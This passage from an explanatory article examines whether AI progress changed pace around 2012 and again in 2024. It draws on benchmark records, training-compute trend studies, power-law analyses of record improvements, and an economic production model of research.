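| Go, again | 2015–2016 | Neural networks combined with tree search | Programs beat top professionals without a handicap |
| Language understanding | 2018–2019 | Pretrained transformers | Winograd scores rose from 64% to 90% |
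| Chess | No lasting change in 2012 | Neural evaluation arrived in 2020 | Ratings rose more slowly after 2008 than before |

The dates are approximate. For translation, they mainly mark when methods changed. No single test covers the years before and after, so there is no direct measure of whether the pace of progress changed too.

The records suggest that speech recognition improved first, followed by image recognition and then object detection. This is nearly the reverse of the order in a popular version of this history, which has a single turning point. *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a blog post on Entropic Thoughts, describes object detection suddenly improving in 2012 or 2013 and bringing speech and image recognition along with it.

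### One transition or several

The best argument for a single transition is that neural networks caused most of these changes. A common cause can take effect at different times if each field first has to work out how to use it. Methods also spread between fields. Ott and colleagues point out that convolutional networks moved from vision to text classification, and transformers later moved from language to vision. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, researchers adopted dropout and batch normalization, two techniques for training deep networks, because they improved ImageNet scores.

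But the neural networks of 2012 weren't enough to produce the later changes. Translation benefited from attention, and language understanding needed pretraining on huge amounts of text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that transformers beat convolutional networks in vision only after pretraining on far more than ImageNet's million or so images.

Two other changes had nothing to do with deep learning. Progress in Go sped up in 2006 with a new search method. In limit poker, the exploitability of the best program fell by a factor of more than 100 between 2011 and 2014. If poker were the only long record, 2012 would look like a turning point for game-solving algorithms.

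The year 2012 is therefore a fair date for the change in speech and image recognition, but not for AI as a whole. Later changes were related to that one, but each also needed its own inventions.

### The growth of computing power

Computing power is easier to track than ideas. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how much computation went into training 123 milestone systems. They divide the record into three trends:

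| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | Plausible range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2010–2022, regular models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months | 4.3-fold |
| 2015–2022, very large models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months | 2.3-fold |

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" finds that the computation used to train models began growing much faster around 2010, though the amount didn't jump at that point. Starting the second period in 2012 instead barely changes the result. The third trend began with AlphaGo in late 2015, at roughly 100 times the computation of regular models, and the paper attributes it to the budgets of large companies. The paper sorts models into the two later groups partly by intuition and describes the distinction as uncertain.

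OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* had estimated a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. An addendum put the doubling time from 1959 to 2012 at about two years, so both studies found a similar acceleration. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI overestimated the later growth rate by fitting one line through both regular and very large models. The choice of models can also make growth look slower. Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled after 2018, since GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much computation to train in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

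The timing suggests that computing power helped cause the changes in speech and vision. OpenAI notes that researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning before 2012. But some large advances needed little computation or even reduced it. OpenAI estimates that the first deep Q-network for Atari took about 1/200 as much computation to train as AlexNet. The transformer beat a 2014 neural translation system with 1/61 as much training computation, according to OpenAI's later efficiency data. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60% using later techniques.

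Spending was also partly a result of the progress, because companies had much better reason to spend once neural networks started winning contests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

### What large collections of benchmarks can show

The study by Ott and colleagues covered 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, but most had too few results to show a pattern. The researchers required at least five results spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A program then grouped the curves by shape:

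- 460 rose fairly steadily (43%).
- 378 rose early and then leveled off (35%).
- 241 stayed flat for a while and then rose in a burst (22%).

Late bursts are therefore common, and Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable. But the program rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so a burst could be tiny in absolute terms. The data came from Papers with Code, which held only about a third of published record results in a small sample the researchers checked.

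The study is a poor test of a break in 2012 because its data begin in 2008 and the number of benchmarks started rising only in 2013. It uses ImageNet as its example of steady growth, probably because the collection has few ImageNet results from before AlexNet.

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, asked how often records improve by unusually large amounts. They used 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks and converted error rates to log-odds:

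log-odds = ln(error / (1 − error))

On this scale, improvements tend to shrink as a benchmark ages, and the tenth is typically about a quarter as large as the first. About one improvement in 50 is ten times larger than recent ones. AlexNet's gain was 4.7 times the previous year's on the same scale, so it was large but not extraordinary.

The model treats large gains as random variation around a declining average and cannot represent a lasting change of pace. Erdil and Sevilla first developed it on speedruns, which are contests to finish a video game as fast as possible. They found lasting changes of pace in a few speedrun records but left those for later work. No AI benchmark in their data had more than 13 improvements, too few to tell exactly how the gains shrink.

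Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combined results from 8,858 pairings of a task and a dataset into one index, much as a stock index combines share prices. They compared the index and several individual records with a standard economic formula:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant computing jobs, and A is a constant that sets the scale. Doubling the computing power raises output by only 15%, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74%. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from data on the research industry's payrolls instead of choosing them to fit AI progress.

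The formula fits five decades of research papers and patents reasonably well without a break in 2012. In recent years, benchmark records have grown faster than it predicts. One likely reason is that AI's share of all computing has risen, whereas the formula assumes it stayed constant. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

The benchmark index is weak evidence against a break because it has only 14 yearly values, starting in 2009, and so covers just three years before AlexNet. It also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, even if scores on existing benchmarks stay the same.

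### Other explanations for the change

ImageNet didn't follow the pattern of quick early gains often seen on new benchmarks. It was only two years old when AlexNet won, but the first year's gain was small. Progress also sped up on older benchmarks, such as Switchboard and PASCAL VOC. The benchmark's newness explains more of the progress in Atari, where the standard test software appeared only in 2012 and there was no long earlier trend to break.

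Three people built AlexNet with two graphics cards, and most of the extra teams arrived after its win, so more researchers and money can't explain the first jump in image classification. Resources may matter more for later records. Ott and colleagues report that Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues studied 25 popular benchmarks and found that long-running collaborations between universities and large technology companies dominated the record-setting results.

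The choice of scale matters more for speech than for images. AlexNet's gain was several times the previous year's on all three scales. For telephone speech, the relative rate of improvement tripled, but the rate in percentage points rose only from about 1.4 a year to 1.7. The earlier rate is a long average that hides the slow years of the mid-2000s. Direct comparisons, in which deep networks clearly beat the older method, are better evidence of a change in speech recognition.

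A single example of a break is weak evidence, because it may have been chosen for its size. If one improvement in 50 is unusually large, a collection of 1,552 will contain about 30, so a writer looking for a dramatic break can always find one. But selective reporting doesn't easily explain why speech recognition, image classification and object detection all sped up within about three years, each after adopting deep networks.

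### A possible break in 2024

Researchers have since looked for a similar change among language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that ability rose roughly in a straight line, but a formal search identified a possible change of pace in April 2024. The yearly gain rose from 0.352 units to 0.689, a factor of 1.95. This fell just short of the factor of two that the researchers required to call it an acceleration, though they could have chosen a different threshold. METR's measure of task length also suggests faster progress, with its doubling time falling from seven months to about four in 2024.

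By November 2026 the evidence for faster progress was stronger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on its combined capability index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Models without such training gained 6 points a year. These three results aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models. Training computation doesn't show a matching change. Epoch AI describes a steady fivefold yearly increase for leading language models since 2020.

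*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that apparently exponential progress can come from a series of technologies that each improve quickly and then slow. It models basic language ability and reasoning as two such technologies, and argues that exponential progress will end if new breakthroughs stop. The older records partly support this. Go programs improved quickly after 2006, slowed after 2012 and sped up again with neural networks. But the paper shows only that its model produces a curve of roughly the right shape, and other models could do the same.

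Past records are little help in predicting the next breakthrough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers sudden, broad improvements in algorithms rare but possible, and calls the evidence highly limited.
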